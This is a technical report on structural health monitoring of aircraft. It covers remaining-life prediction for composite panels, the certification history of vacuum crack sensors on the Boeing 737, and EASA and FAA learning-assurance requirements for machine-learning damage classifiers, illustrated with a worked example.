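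Panels with similar early readings can still have different fatigue lives. The test panel that lasted 133,000 cycles most resembled two training panels, which lasted 145,000 and 452,000 cycles. The printed formula for the weights also needs correcting before reuse. It makes each weight proportional to the difference between two panels, so the least similar panel would count most.

Neural networks have had mixed results on such panels. In the acoustic-emission study of 13 panels, Galanopoulos and colleagues trained 200 small networks on ten features of the acoustic signals from ten panels and tested them on the other three. The average error was about 102,000 cycles over the whole life and 71,000 over the second half. The test panels lasted 242,000–345,000 cycles, so always predicting immediate failure would have done almost as well in the second half, with an average error of about 72,000.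 The uncertainty interval was based on disagreement between the networks, so it did not include the natural scatter between panels.

The tests on five-stiffener panels were more demanding, because the training data came only from single-stiffener ones. The large panels measured 1,100 by 850 mm, had optical fibres along the three middle stiffeners, and lasted from 540,000 to 1.14 million cycles under compression. The researchers trained a separate LSTM network on each small panel and gave more weight to networks from panels whose readings were similar to those of the large panel.

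On two large panels, the networks' 90% intervals contained the true remaining life for almost 80% of the test. On the third, they did so only near the beginning and end, although the predictions were too short rather than too long. The intervals from Gaussian processes contained the true life for only about 25% of the test on the first two panels. These results are encouraging for a new type of structure, but the models predicted the fraction of life remaining, and an operator would need to know the total life to convert that into flights. The team also had to choose a failure threshold from the small panels, and they acknowledge that it does not correspond to a known damage size or loss of stiffness.

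### How to score a prediction

The average error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and true remaining life, is easy to understand, but averaging over the whole test can favour the wrong model. In the acoustic-emission study, a Gaussian process with one signal feature had an average error of 74,000 cycles, against 114,300 for a version with ten features. In the second half of life, the ten-feature version was more accurate, with an error of 71,700 cycles against 108,500. The researchers therefore proposed an average that gives more weight to errors near failure.

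An average error should also be compared with a simple baseline. On the shortest-lived test panel in the strain study, the similarity-weighted model had an average error of 42,900 cycles. Its predictions began when only 63,000 cycles remained, so predicting zero every time would have given an average error of about 32,000 cycles. The model's root-mean-square error was almost equal to its average error, so the size of the error hardly changed. Close to failure, the model must therefore have overestimated the panel's remaining life by roughly 43,000 cycles.

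Coverage is the share of cases in which the stated interval contains the true life. The builder should report it together with the interval's width, and count structures as well as readings. If three panels are tested and the interval contains the true life throughout every test, the builder can be 95% confident only that it would do so for at least 37% of similar panels.

A useful prediction must also arrive early enough for someone to act on it. In the strain study, the similarity-weighted predictions began 53%, 77% and 49% of the way through the three panels' lives, because the model made them only after a panel had entered its last damage state before failure. The builder should report the point after which predictions stay within an agreed error, and whether that leaves enough time to arrange an inspection or order a part.

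Finally, the score should depend on the direction of the error. The following illustration has two models with the same average error, 1,000 flights:

| Part | True remaining life | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 flights | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 flights | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 flights | 11,000 | 13,000 |

If the operator replaces each part 500 flights before its predicted end of life, all three parts last until replacement with model A, but parts 1 and 3 fail before replacement with model B.

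A score can reflect this by counting each flight of overestimated life 19 times and each flight of underestimated life once. Model A then has an average penalty of 1,000 and model B 13,000. With this 19-to-1 ratio, the prediction that minimises the expected penalty is the life that the structure has a 95% chance of exceeding. A safety-critical part would need a much higher ratio. None of the studies above used a score that penalises overestimates more heavily in this way.

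### Present uses and the evidence an authority would need

Airlines already use failure predictions for aircraft systems and engines. *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (El Mir, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a Lufthansa Technik platform that helps avoid up to 30% of unscheduled component removals. Mechanics replace such components often, which gives the models many failures to learn from. Composite wings rarely fail, and the life predictions in this section all come from laboratory specimens. Galanopoulos and colleagues write that they do not propose their acoustic-emission method for use in service.

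For now, a life prediction for a composite structure is best suited to planning, such as choosing which aircraft to inspect first. If a prediction can only bring an inspection forward, an overestimate leaves the existing schedule in place. If it can postpone an inspection, the same error removes a safeguard, so the authority would need much stronger evidence. The conditions below are inferred from the experiments and the damage-tolerance rules, and are not an official list:

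- **The right end of life:** The experiments ran until the specimens failed. An aircraft part needs repair much earlier, when it can no longer carry ultimate load. The builder would have to stop some fatigue tests early and measure the remaining strength.
- **Predictions fixed in advance:** The software must make each prediction using only the data available at that moment, with no scaling by the final reading.
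- **Realistic structures:** El Mir and colleagues identify validation on structures that are not oversimplified as a gap in the research. Coupons and small panels can support the choice of method, but they cannot replace tests on the actual design.
- **Unfamiliar events:** The tests should include impacts, repairs, lost sensors and changes of load that were absent from training, with separate results for the shortest-lived structures.
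- **Known loads:** The operator needs to record the loads in service and withdraw the prediction if they exceed those it assumed.
- **Enough structures:** To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of structures outlast the predicted safe life, the builder would need 59 independent structures without a single early failure. The studies above tested their models on between three and 11.

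## Getting a monitor accepted in place of an aircraft inspection

Replacing an inspection with a monitor removes a safeguard, so the builder needs approval from the authority that required the inspection. The best-documented precedent is a vacuum sensor that detects fatigue cracks in metal parts of the Boeing 737. It uses no machine learning and monitors only places where engineers already expect cracks.

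### Guidance, rules and MSG-3

The main guide for builders is ARP6461A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Implementation of Structural Health Monitoring on Fixed Wing Aircraft* (2021). It covers how to define, develop and certify monitors for civil airframes. It is a recommended practice, not law, so following it does not in itself earn approval. *New Guidelines for Implementation of Structural Health Monitoring in Aerospace Applications* (Foote, 2013) explains that manufacturers, airlines, regulators and researchers wrote the first version partly because a lack of accepted practices was slowing adoption.

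The FAA added its own guidance in 2021 in the form of a 13-page template. *Testing for Certification of CVM Sensors on the 737NG Aft Pressure Bulkhead*, by Tidwell, Jarecki and colleagues, summarises the template under four topics: performance, reliability and durability, continued airworthiness, and compliance. Each applicant adapts the template into a paper for its own project and agrees the paper's terms with the FAA. The FAA chose this approach over a general advisory circular, so the terms can differ between projects.

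The route to approval also depends on where the inspection came from. Most scheduled inspections of a new aircraft type come from MSG-3, the industry's maintenance-planning method. Engineers consider damage from accidents, the environment and fatigue, and choose tasks and intervals that will find it in time. Under the airline working group's 2009 proposal, one task they can choose is a scheduled monitor reading, which has an interval and so fits into the plan like any other inspection.

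Manufacturers add other inspections later, through service bulletins, when cracks appear in aircraft already flying. If the cracks affect safety, the FAA makes the inspection compulsory with an airworthiness directive. The two 737 inspections described in most detail below were added this way, so approval for the sensors went through Boeing and the FAA instead of MSG-3.

An airline may also need its own permission. AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs* (2022) describes how operators obtain FAA authorisation to use aircraft health data to meet maintenance requirements.

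### The approval steps in the 737 programme

The six steps below follow the general order of definition, development and certification. The details come from the 737 programme and are not SAE's own list.

**Stating the intended function.** The first Boeing application was on a set of aluminium fittings in the 737's centre wing box, which joins the wings inside the fuselage. Boeing issued a service bulletin after fittings cracked at 21,000 flight cycles, according to FAA slides (2014). Roach and Rice (2020) write in *Application and Certification of Comparative Vacuum Monitoring Sensors for Structural Health Monitoring*, a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, that the sensor had to find a crack before it ran from one fastener hole to the next, a distance of about 33 mm. This definition gave the team a specific part, crack path and crack size to test against.

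The sensor is a thin plastic pad with fine channels on its underside, glued to the metal. A hand-held instrument draws a vacuum in some channels while the others hold air. A crack under the pad lets air leak into the vacuum channels, and the instrument measures the leak.

**Showing that the monitor finds the damage.** Roach and Rice grew fatigue cracks in 20 wing-box fittings, eight new and 12 taken from aircraft. Five of the used fittings already had natural cracks. A crack counted as detected only if the instrument still measured the leak it caused after the team removed the load and loosened the fasteners, because an unloaded crack can close.

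Sealant more than doubled the average distance a crack ran under the pad before the sensors detected it. In service, a layer of sealant covers the fittings to contain fuel vapour, and it also keeps outside air from reaching a crack. In early tests without sealant, the sensors detected cracks that had run an average of 2.4 mm under the pad. With sealant, a crack had to connect two channels before it caused a leak, and the average rose to 5.3 mm. Tests on bare fittings alone would therefore have overstated the sensor's sensitivity.

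To calculate a90/95, the researchers used the detection-size method that Xia and colleagues applied to other crack sensors. They took base-10 logarithms of the 20 crack lengths, measured in inches:

log(a90/95) = mean + *K* × standard deviation = −0.683 + 1.926 × 0.0491

The factor *K* accounts for the small sample of 20 cracks. The result is 0.258 inches (6.6 mm) under the pad. Adding the average 14 mm from the hole's centre to the pad gives an a90/95 of 20.6 mm, well below the required 33 mm.

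This figure is slightly too low because it uses an average distance, and the distance varied between fittings. Applying the same method to the total crack lengths gives about 22 mm, which still leaves a wide margin. However, the requirement was a crack size, not the measured performance of inspectors, so the test did not directly compare the sensor with the inspection it would replace.

Roach and Rice report no false alarms in these tests, or in more than 200 fatigue tests of this kind of sensor. If each test counts as one trial, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5% per test, at 95% confidence.

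**Qualifying the hardware.** The next application was the aft pressure bulkhead, the wall that closes the rear of the pressurised cabin. Tidwell and colleagues, who work for Boeing, Delta and the sensor's manufacturer, describe two kinds of environmental test. One checked that the equipment still worked after exposure to conditions such as heat, humidity, altitude, vibration and ice. Boeing could reuse most of these tests from the wing-box programme because the hardware was similar. The other kind checked that the equipment could still detect a crack. This required new specimens that matched the bulkhead, including some under compression, which might press a crack shut and stop the leak that reveals it.

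Routine maintenance can also interfere with a sensor. In the wing-box programme, anti-corrosion fluid had no appreciable effect on detection, but Boeing still decided to put a warning stencil beside the bulkhead sensors so that mechanics would keep the fluid off them.

**Assessing the effects of failure.** A missed crack in the bulkhead could be very serious. According to a US Department of Transportation directive for older 737s, cracks in the same part could lead to rapid decompression. The sensor is therefore designed to make its own faults visible. At each reading, the instrument checks that air can flow through the channels, and a loose sensor leaks and triggers an alarm. A broken sensor should lead to an unnecessary inspection, not hide a crack. The self-check offers no protection if a crack runs past the pad instead of under it.

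**Writing the maintenance instructions.** Delta added installation and operating procedures, training and continued-airworthiness instructions for the wing-box sensors to its maintenance programme. Boeing put the procedure in its 737 inspection manual, the first monitoring procedure included there. Airlines can currently inspect the bulkhead from behind every 1,200 flights, using low-frequency eddy currents, or from the front every 3,800 flights, using high-frequency ones. Under the proposed instructions, they would check the sensor every 1,200 flights. An airline that now inspects from the front would need about three times as many checks, but Tidwell and colleagues expect each to take 15 minutes instead of 24 hours, because nobody has to remove the rear galley or climb into the tail.

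Delta fitted 68 sensors to wing-box fittings on seven 737s and read them every 90 days for more than four years. The more than 2,400 readings stayed in the range for uncracked metal, and the airline continued its normal inspections until Boeing had approved the sensors. These flights are good evidence of durability and a low false-alarm rate, but they provide almost no evidence about how well the sensors detect cracks, because the sensors recorded none.

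A longer trial might not solve this problem. If one bulkhead in 100 cracked each year, a fleet of 64 monitored aircraft would take about 45 years to produce enough cracks for NASA's 29-specimen test. Evidence that the monitor detects cracks therefore has to come mainly from cracks grown in the laboratory.

### Where approval of the 737 sensors stands

| Part of the 737 | Source of the inspection | Status of the sensor |
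|---|---|---|
| Wing-box fittings | Boeing service bulletin, issued for economic reasons | Accepted as an alternative inspection in 2016 |
| Structure supporting a Wi-Fi antenna | Airworthiness requirements for the antenna installation | FAA-approved as an alternative |
| Aft pressure bulkhead | Safety bulletin that an FAA directive makes compulsory | Awaiting FAA approval at the end of August 2026 |

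Regulators have therefore granted maintenance credit for the sensors separately for each part. Aviation Week's *Structural Health Sensors Come Of Age* describes the antenna approval as the first FAA-certified application of the technology. The maker applied for that approval in January 2019. A Delta vice president told the magazine that the check takes about an hour during an overnight stop, instead of a full day in a hangar.

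Getting the sensors accepted for the bulkhead has taken much longer than the sponsors expected. Work began in 2018, and Boeing launched the certification project in 2022. In *Assessing the Performance CVM Sensors for Monitoring the 737 Aft Pressure Bulkhead*, Roach, Lynch-Staunton and colleagues (2023) reported that the team had completed a sensor validation programme guided by the FAA's template. Tidwell and colleagues later expected FAA approval in December 2025.

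That date passed without approval. According to Structural Monitoring Systems' *Appendix 4E Preliminary final report* (2026), a stock-exchange filing by the sensor's developer, Boeing found a problem with the project's scope during its review, and the certification plan had to change. The FAA received the revised plan and the service bulletin in April 2026. It scheduled its review of the plan to begin on 7 October and expected to start on the bulletin on 24 October, although the company described both dates as indicative. The sensors were already on 64 Delta aircraft and two from another large US airline.

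Airlines might still have to do the old inspection for a time after a monitor is approved. Tidwell and colleagues write that the FAA and Boeing's safety staff were considering keeping it until there was enough in-service experience with the sensors. They ask researchers for statistical methods that could justify a monitor as the only accepted inspection, and warn that without them the economic benefit will not advance. An airline saves little by using a sensor if it still has to remove the galley for the old inspection.

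### What would differ for a carbon-fibre wing

A monitor for impact damage across a carbon-fibre wing would need much more evidence than one for the wing-box fittings. Twenty cracks were enough for the fittings because they all started near a fastener and grew towards a sensor. A dropped tool can hit a wing anywhere, and the signal from a delamination depends on the skin's thickness, the nearest stiffener and the distance to each sensor.

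A single impact can cause full-size damage, so the builder would need the handbook's method, with at least 40 damage sites for each detection curve. If the wing had ten kinds of location, each needing its own curve, the programme would need at least 400 sites, although validated simulations could reduce that number. SAE International's *Guidance for Assessing the Damage Detection Capability of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (2025) says builders should consider whether the document's methods apply to each system.

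Guided-wave signals are also harder to interpret. A leak in a vacuum sensor has few possible causes besides a crack or a faulty sensor, whereas temperature, load and repairs can all change a guided wave. Lindgren, in *History and Challenges for Structural Health Monitoring (SHM)*, a review from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, notes that inspectors can calibrate portable equipment before each inspection. Nobody has found an equivalent way to calibrate fixed sensors that depend on the material's response.

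The builder would also have to identify which inspection the monitor replaces. The 737 sensors correspond to specific eddy-current or visual checks for cracks. Barely visible impact damage on a composite wing has no such scheduled check. Lindgren notes that instrumented inspections of composites usually follow an event, such as a known impact. A monitor could therefore detect impacts that people miss, or replace the scan that follows a reported impact.

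These two uses need different evidence. For the first, the builder has to show how often the monitor detects an impact severe enough to matter. For the second, the aircraft would return to service if the monitor raised no alarm, so the monitor would have to detect the resulting damage about as reliably as the scan does. If the monitor also relied on a neural network, the authority would need assurance about the learned software as well as all the tests above.

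### Monitors on composite aircraft

CompositesWorld's *Structural health monitoring*, written in about 2015, describes several monitors on aircraft with composite structure. Some of these installations may have changed since.

| Monitor | What it detects | Use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic sensors around a door in Airbus A350 carbon-fibre skin | Stringers separating from the skin | Trials on two test aircraft and two ground structures |
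| Strain gauges on the Airbus A400M | Loads, including hard landings | Optional aid to maintenance planning |
| Wires under the tail of the Airbus A340-500/600 and A380 | Contact with the runway | Warns the crew, who can order an inspection |

None of these has a documented approval to replace a damage inspection of composite structure. The door sensors were still in trials, and the A400M system measures loads, not damage. Lindgren writes that the US Air Force has installed damage-detecting sensors on its fixed-wing aircraft only as experiments, although research began in the late 1970s. More recently, Structural Monitoring Systems reported that Airbus was still evaluating further uses for the vacuum sensor.

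The tail-strike system has come closest to changing how a structure is designed. If the tail touches the runway on take-off, a wire breaks and the crew receive a warning. They can then have the damage inspected before the next flight, so designers no longer had to make the tail strong enough to stay in service after a strike, which saved weight. The wires only detect contact, so inspectors still have to assess the damage.

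Manufacturers also use monitors in ground tests. Boeing monitored acoustic emission during fatigue tests of the 777's carbon-fibre horizontal stabiliser, and Airbus fitted several kinds of sensor to the A380's test airframe, which included a carbon-fibre centre wing box. Engineers can stop the loading in a ground test to look for damage, and a false alarm wastes some test time.

### The case for caution and the reply

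Airbus has been more confident about sensors that monitor one spot than about monitoring large areas. Clemens Bockenheimer, who led the company's monitoring work, told CompositesWorld that engineers know how to prove what a local sensor detects because it resembles a conventional inspection. They were still working out how to do this for a monitor covering a whole structure. Holger Speckmann of Testia, an inspection company in the Airbus group, said that a sensor is ready only for a particular use on a particular aircraft. He warned that some suppliers claimed their technology was ready because it had flown, although they had not finished the laboratory tests that should come first.

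Lindgren's evidence supports this caution. The Air Force's first acoustic-emission monitors raised so many false alarms that they caused much unnecessary maintenance. In one published test of guided waves, moving a sensor by 1 mm relative to an open fastener hole changed detection capability by more than 100%. A US Navy programme spent millions of dollars testing several types of sensor on various structures but could not establish their sensitivity for all the intended parts. These examples come mostly from metal aircraft, but a composite wing also has fasteners, joints and many sensor positions.

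Supporters of monitoring reply that the cost of inspections justifies the effort. Toby Chandler, then head of Structural Monitoring Systems, said that airlines lose an estimated $150,000–200,000 in revenue for each day a single-aisle aircraft is out of service. His company sells the sensors, so the figure needs checking against an airline's own costs. Amrita Kumar of Acellent Technologies, which makes the sensors in the A350 trials, argued that one approval would make the next easier and hoped for a first composite approval within two to three years. The 737 programme only partly supports her argument that later approvals would be easier. Boeing reused some test results, but the bulkhead still took more than eight years to reach its FAA review.

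A stronger reply is that a monitor does not have to cover a whole aircraft to be useful. According to the same article, 53% of in-service fuselage damage on long-haul aircraft occurs around the passenger and cargo doors. A monitor limited to those areas would have to work across fewer combinations of thickness, stiffener and sensor distance, although vehicles and loading equipment could still hit those areas at many points. Airbus chose this location for its A350 trials.

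Builders can also ask for less credit at first. Lindgren describes an approach at Delta in which a crack sensor supplements the normal inspection instead of replacing it. Technicians read the sensor between major overhauls, which allows a longer inspection interval. They still perform the normal inspection during the overhaul, when the part is easy to reach, and can catch anything the sensor has missed. On a composite aircraft, the same arrangement would let a builder compare years of readings with inspection results before asking an authority to rely on the monitor alone.

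## Assuring the machine-learning part under aviation rules

The vacuum sensor on the 737 measures a leak directly, so Boeing and the FAA did not have to assess any machine-learning software. They would have to do so for a monitor that relies on a neural network. ARP6461A guides the approval of the monitor as a whole, but aviation has no finished standard for the network.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit a trained model

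Developers of airborne software follow the DO-178C standard, and ARP4754B covers the aircraft systems that contain the software. Engineers start with requirements for the system, such as "raise an alarm when the damage index exceeds 0.5". They break these down into requirements for each piece of software and link every line of code to one of them. A reviewer can then trace any line to its requirement and easily spot lines that have none.

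A neural network also runs on ordinary code, but that code does little more than multiply and add. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which come from the training data and may number in the millions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that people cannot interpret these weights and so cannot link them directly to requirements.

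Code coverage, the usual check on software testing, also fails for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have run, because code that never ran may contain a fault. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. One reading from an undamaged panel would therefore give a disbond classifier full coverage without showing whether it can recognise a disbond.

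The amount of evidence required depends on what happens if the software fails. Engineers assign each item an assurance level from A to E, which broadly follows the FAA's five classes of failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) for now limits supervised learning to levels below B and unsupervised learning to level D. Designers can sometimes give an item a lower level because another part of the system backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for items within the machine-learning part.

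If a missed disbond could destroy the aircraft and no inspection would find it first, the classifier would probably need level A or B, so EASA would not accept it under these limits. An autoencoder that learns only from undamaged structures counts as unsupervised learning, so it could reach only level D. Its builder would still need data from damaged structures, because EASA requires labelled test data even when the training data have no labels.

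### Learning assurance step by step

EASA replaces line-by-line tracing with learning assurance, which aims to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements on unseen data. Ordinary assurance methods still apply to the rest of the system.

The developer first defines the operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational design domain. This is a list of parameters, such as temperature and sensor characteristics, each with a permitted range. A range may be narrower than what the aircraft encounters, provided the system does not rely on the model outside that range. One parameter's range can depend on another's, for example if a model works in the cold only when the structure is dry.

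The next requirements cover the accuracy, origin and labelling of the data, and how well the data represent the operating conditions. To check for gaps, EASA suggests dividing the conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. Five temperature bands, three loads, three moisture levels, four disbond positions and four disbond lengths give 720 boxes. For the later check on the tests, EASA asks only that they cover every pair of parameters, which could take as few as 20 combinations here. Testing so few is practical, but it could miss an error that appears only when a structure is cold, wet and heavily loaded at once.

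The developer divides the data into three sets for training, choosing settings (validation) and final testing. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two. Taken literally, this does not prevent the leakage described earlier, because two readings from one panel count as different data points. A builder should therefore require that the sets share no panels.

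During training, the developer records the settings and results and shows that repeating the process gives a similar model. The model must then stay fixed, because EASA does not currently accept models that keep learning in service.

The hardest step is to verify generalisation, which is how well the model performs on new data. EASA asks for a numerical limit on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in service. One formula from statistical learning theory is:

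gap < √((*d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the type of model is. For a fairly small network with *d* = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points. A model with no errors in training could therefore still be wrong 23% of the time. Reducing the limit to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large to use for neural networks. As an alternative, it suggests calculating the limit from a separate test set, which does not depend on the model's complexity but requires many test cases.

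The developer also tests the model with noisy inputs, at the edges of its operating conditions and outside them. After converting the model to run on the installed equipment, the developer repeats the tests there, because simplified arithmetic or a different processor can change the model's outputs. In service, the system records data so that the developer can detect a decline in performance.

EASA (2024) announced the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project that sought practical ways to carry out these steps. The project's early results informed the guidance on completeness. According to EASA, completeness must be judged separately for each application, which usually takes a lot of expert work.

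### Where the rules stand

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, is writing the planned international standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which identifies the gaps in existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee's next meeting is on 7 December, and its reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

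The first edition of the standard will cover supervised learning up to level C, with models that do not change in service. An autoencoder used for novelty detection therefore appears to fall outside its scope. The edition also excludes cybersecurity and human factors, so it will not help with tampering or with inspectors who trust the monitor too much.

EASA is writing European rules in parallel. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the consultation was due to close in February 2026 and that the FAA and Boeing were in the group that helped develop the proposal. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each part of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). At the end of May 2026,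 EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not include the second proposal. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, mentioned only the first.

Until those rules exist, builders can use EASA's concept paper, described above. It is not binding, but EASA can apply its contents to individual projects. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that act with little or no human involvement. A disbond classifier that advises a technician does not need reinforcement learning or that degree of autonomy.

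The FAA is working from individual projects towards general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its first example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function for the trial. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses to settle new certification questions.

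This precedent is of limited help to a monitor's builder. The Collins network replaces a slower algorithm, which its developer can presumably run to get the correct answer for as many test cases as they want. No such algorithm exists for real disbonds, so each independent test case requires another damaged structure.

The EU's AI Act affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, so builders will need to check which dates currently apply. The timing of EASA's own rules matters more for an aircraft monitor.

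Many monitors send their data to a computer on the ground for analysis, and the texts differ in how they cover this. The last column is partly inferred from the scope of each text.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover ground-based analysis of monitor data? |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Apparently not, because its scope is airborne systems and air traffic management |
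| EASA concept paper | Second issue available, third proposed | Yes, it includes maintenance |
| NPA 2025-07 and its planned successor | First proposal published, second not listed by the end of May | Probably later, through changes to the maintenance rules |
| FAA approach | Agreed project by project | Issue papers concern the aircraft and its equipment, but an airline may need authorisation to replace an inspection |
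| EU AI Act | In force, with phased obligations | Only as far as aviation rules apply it |

EASA plans to change the maintenance rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its terms of reference for this rulemaking, lists the regulation on continuing airworthiness among those to be amended and maintenance organisations among those affected.

A missed disbond is just as dangerous when the analysis is done on the ground. In its September paper, EASA proposed that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if the organisation relies on that output for safety without such a check. Both cases can apply to the same monitor. A technician checks every alarm with an ultrasonic scan, but if the operator has dropped the inspection, nobody checks the readings that raise no alarm.

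### EASA's maintenance examples

The concept paper includes two maintenance examples. In the first, software on the ground uses records of weather, cargo, de-icing fluid use and inspections of other aircraft to estimate how much corrosion each part of an aircraft is likely to have. A maintenance planner can then bring an inspection forward or postpone it. The software resembles a monitor that estimates damage from recorded loads or humidity.

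The second example is closer to a disbond monitor. A technician heats a composite part and photographs it with an infrared camera, and a model marks possible delaminations, disbonds or trapped water. EASA would restrict each version of the model to the type of structure, material and damage it was trained for. The technician makes the final decision and signs for the inspection. EASA warns that technicians may look less carefully at areas the model has marked as sound.

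EASA argues that existing rules already allow such equipment. A maintenance organisation may use an alternative to the manufacturer's inspection method if it shows that the alternative detects defects equally well. The manufacturer would define a standard set of samples, and the user would have to show that the trained model classified all of them correctly. This works for a camera that technicians can point at a reference panel, but it is hard to apply to fixed sensors, for which Lindgren found no equivalent form of calibration.

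Both examples describe the system and its use but do not apply the learning-assurance steps. The following example applies them to a permanently installed monitor.

### A classifier for disbonds under a wing stiffener

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Eight transducers sit beside one stringer on a carbon-fibre wing. Every 50 flights, a technician connects a portable reader, which sends guided waves under the stringer and classifies the result as "sound" or "disbond". The manufacturer wants to find disbonds of 30 mm or longer. Inspectors still scan the stringer at each major overhaul, and the safety assessment has assigned the classifier level C.

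The reader gives a result only when the first five operating conditions in the table hold. It cannot check the last one, so the builder must state that a result of "sound" is valid only if that condition also holds.

| Condition | Permitted range | Action outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | This stringer, with no repairs | Inspect by hand until tests cover the repair |
| Aircraft | Parked, engines off | Wait |
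| Skin temperature | −10 to 40°C | Wait or move the aircraft into a hangar |
| Surface | Dry | Dry it and repeat |
| Transducers | All eight pass the electrical check | Replace the faulty one or inspect by hand |
| Damage | Disbonds of 30–150 mm under the stringer | Rely on other inspections |

A parked wing can be colder than −10°C, so in winter the reader will sometimes give no result. The narrower temperature range reduces the number of tests, but it requires a limit on how long an aircraft can go without a valid reading. After another 50 flights without one, a technician inspects the stringer by hand.

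**Data requirements.** The builder makes test sections of skin and stringer with the same materials and sensor layout as the wing, and sets three requirements:

1. An ultrasonic scan confirms the length of every disbond to within 2 mm and confirms that the sound sections have none.
2. All readings from one section, including any noisy copies, belong to only one of the training, validation and test sets.
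3. Every section supplies readings before and after damage in each of five temperature bands. Each set includes disbonds in the middle of the stringer, beside a rib and at the stringer's end.

The second and third requirements guard against the data leakage and temperature effects described earlier. The range of positions also shows whether the classifier works only in the easiest location.

**Generalisation test.** The test set contains 59 sections, each with one disbond about 30 mm long, the shortest that the classifier must find. For each section, the builder chooses one reading at random from those taken after damage. If all 59 disbonds are detected, the builder can be 95% confident that the classifier misses no more than 5% of such disbonds. If the classifier also missed none in training, the builder can be equally confident that the generalisation gap for misses is at most five percentage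 points. The builder also tests a few sections with longer disbonds to check that the classifier does not fail on more severe damage.

This conclusion holds only if the 59 sections represent the wings in service. They should come from several production batches, and different technicians should install the transducers. If one location proves harder than the others, it needs its own test of the same size.

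The builder must also decide in advance what happens after a miss. Allowing one miss would require 93 sections instead of 59. If the builder instead retrains the classifier to correct the miss, the old test set is no longer independent. EASA warns that such changes can make a new test set necessary, here another 59 damaged sections. Finding weaknesses with the validation set first is therefore much cheaper.

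False alarms need a separate test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of readings from undamaged wings raise an alarm, the builder needs 299 independent readings from such wings with no alarms. These can come from aircraft in service while normal inspections continue.

The portable reader stores the installed network's weights with fewer digits than the computer that trained it. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, a rounding error of 0.01 can turn an output of 0.503 into 0.493 and hide a disbond. The builder runs the test readings through the reader and requires every decision to match the original network's. If one differs, the builder treats the conversion as part of training and corrects the error there.

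**Service-monitoring rule.** The airline collects 400 readings a quarter. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would expect about four false alarms. It returns to manual inspections until the builder has found the cause if any of the following happens:

- Inspectors trace ten or more alarms in a quarter to sound structure. If the readings are independent and the rate is still 1%, this would happen by chance in fewer than one quarter in 100.
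- A scan finds a disbond of 30 mm or longer that the classifier missed.
- The average output on sound wings moves outside the range seen in the acceptance tests, in either direction.

The third condition matters because ageing glue could weaken the signals and lower the classifier's output. The monitor would then raise fewer false alarms and appear to be improving while it missed more damage. The scans at each overhaul are the only direct check on missed disbonds, so dropping them would remove both the second condition and the backup inspection.

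### Whether a careful process limits the error rate

A developer could follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a classifier that misses one disbond in ten. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 concentrates too much on the development process and not enough on evaluating the finished model. The FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for properties of the deployed model and show that it meets them. These properties include the expected error, the confidence in that figure, the sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of the data.

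The committee's slides partly address this concern. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, with safety depending on thresholds and accepted levels of error. EASA also requires a test on independent data, which can give a limit on the error rate. But data leakage or wrong labels would make that limit invalid, and a statistical test alone cannot reveal these mistakes.

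Both kinds of evidence are therefore necessary. A monitor's builder is better prepared than many other developers of aviation AI to supply the second, because the inspection industry already expects a measured probability of detection with a confidence bound. The test that measures this probability can also supply the expected error and the confidence that the FAA wants for missed damage.

The objection remains strong for the most critical uses. In the earlier example, a monitor without a backup inspection had to catch 99.6% of serious damage, and demonstrating that would take nearly 800 damaged structures. Better records of the training process would not reduce that number. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B is consistent with this gap in the evidence.

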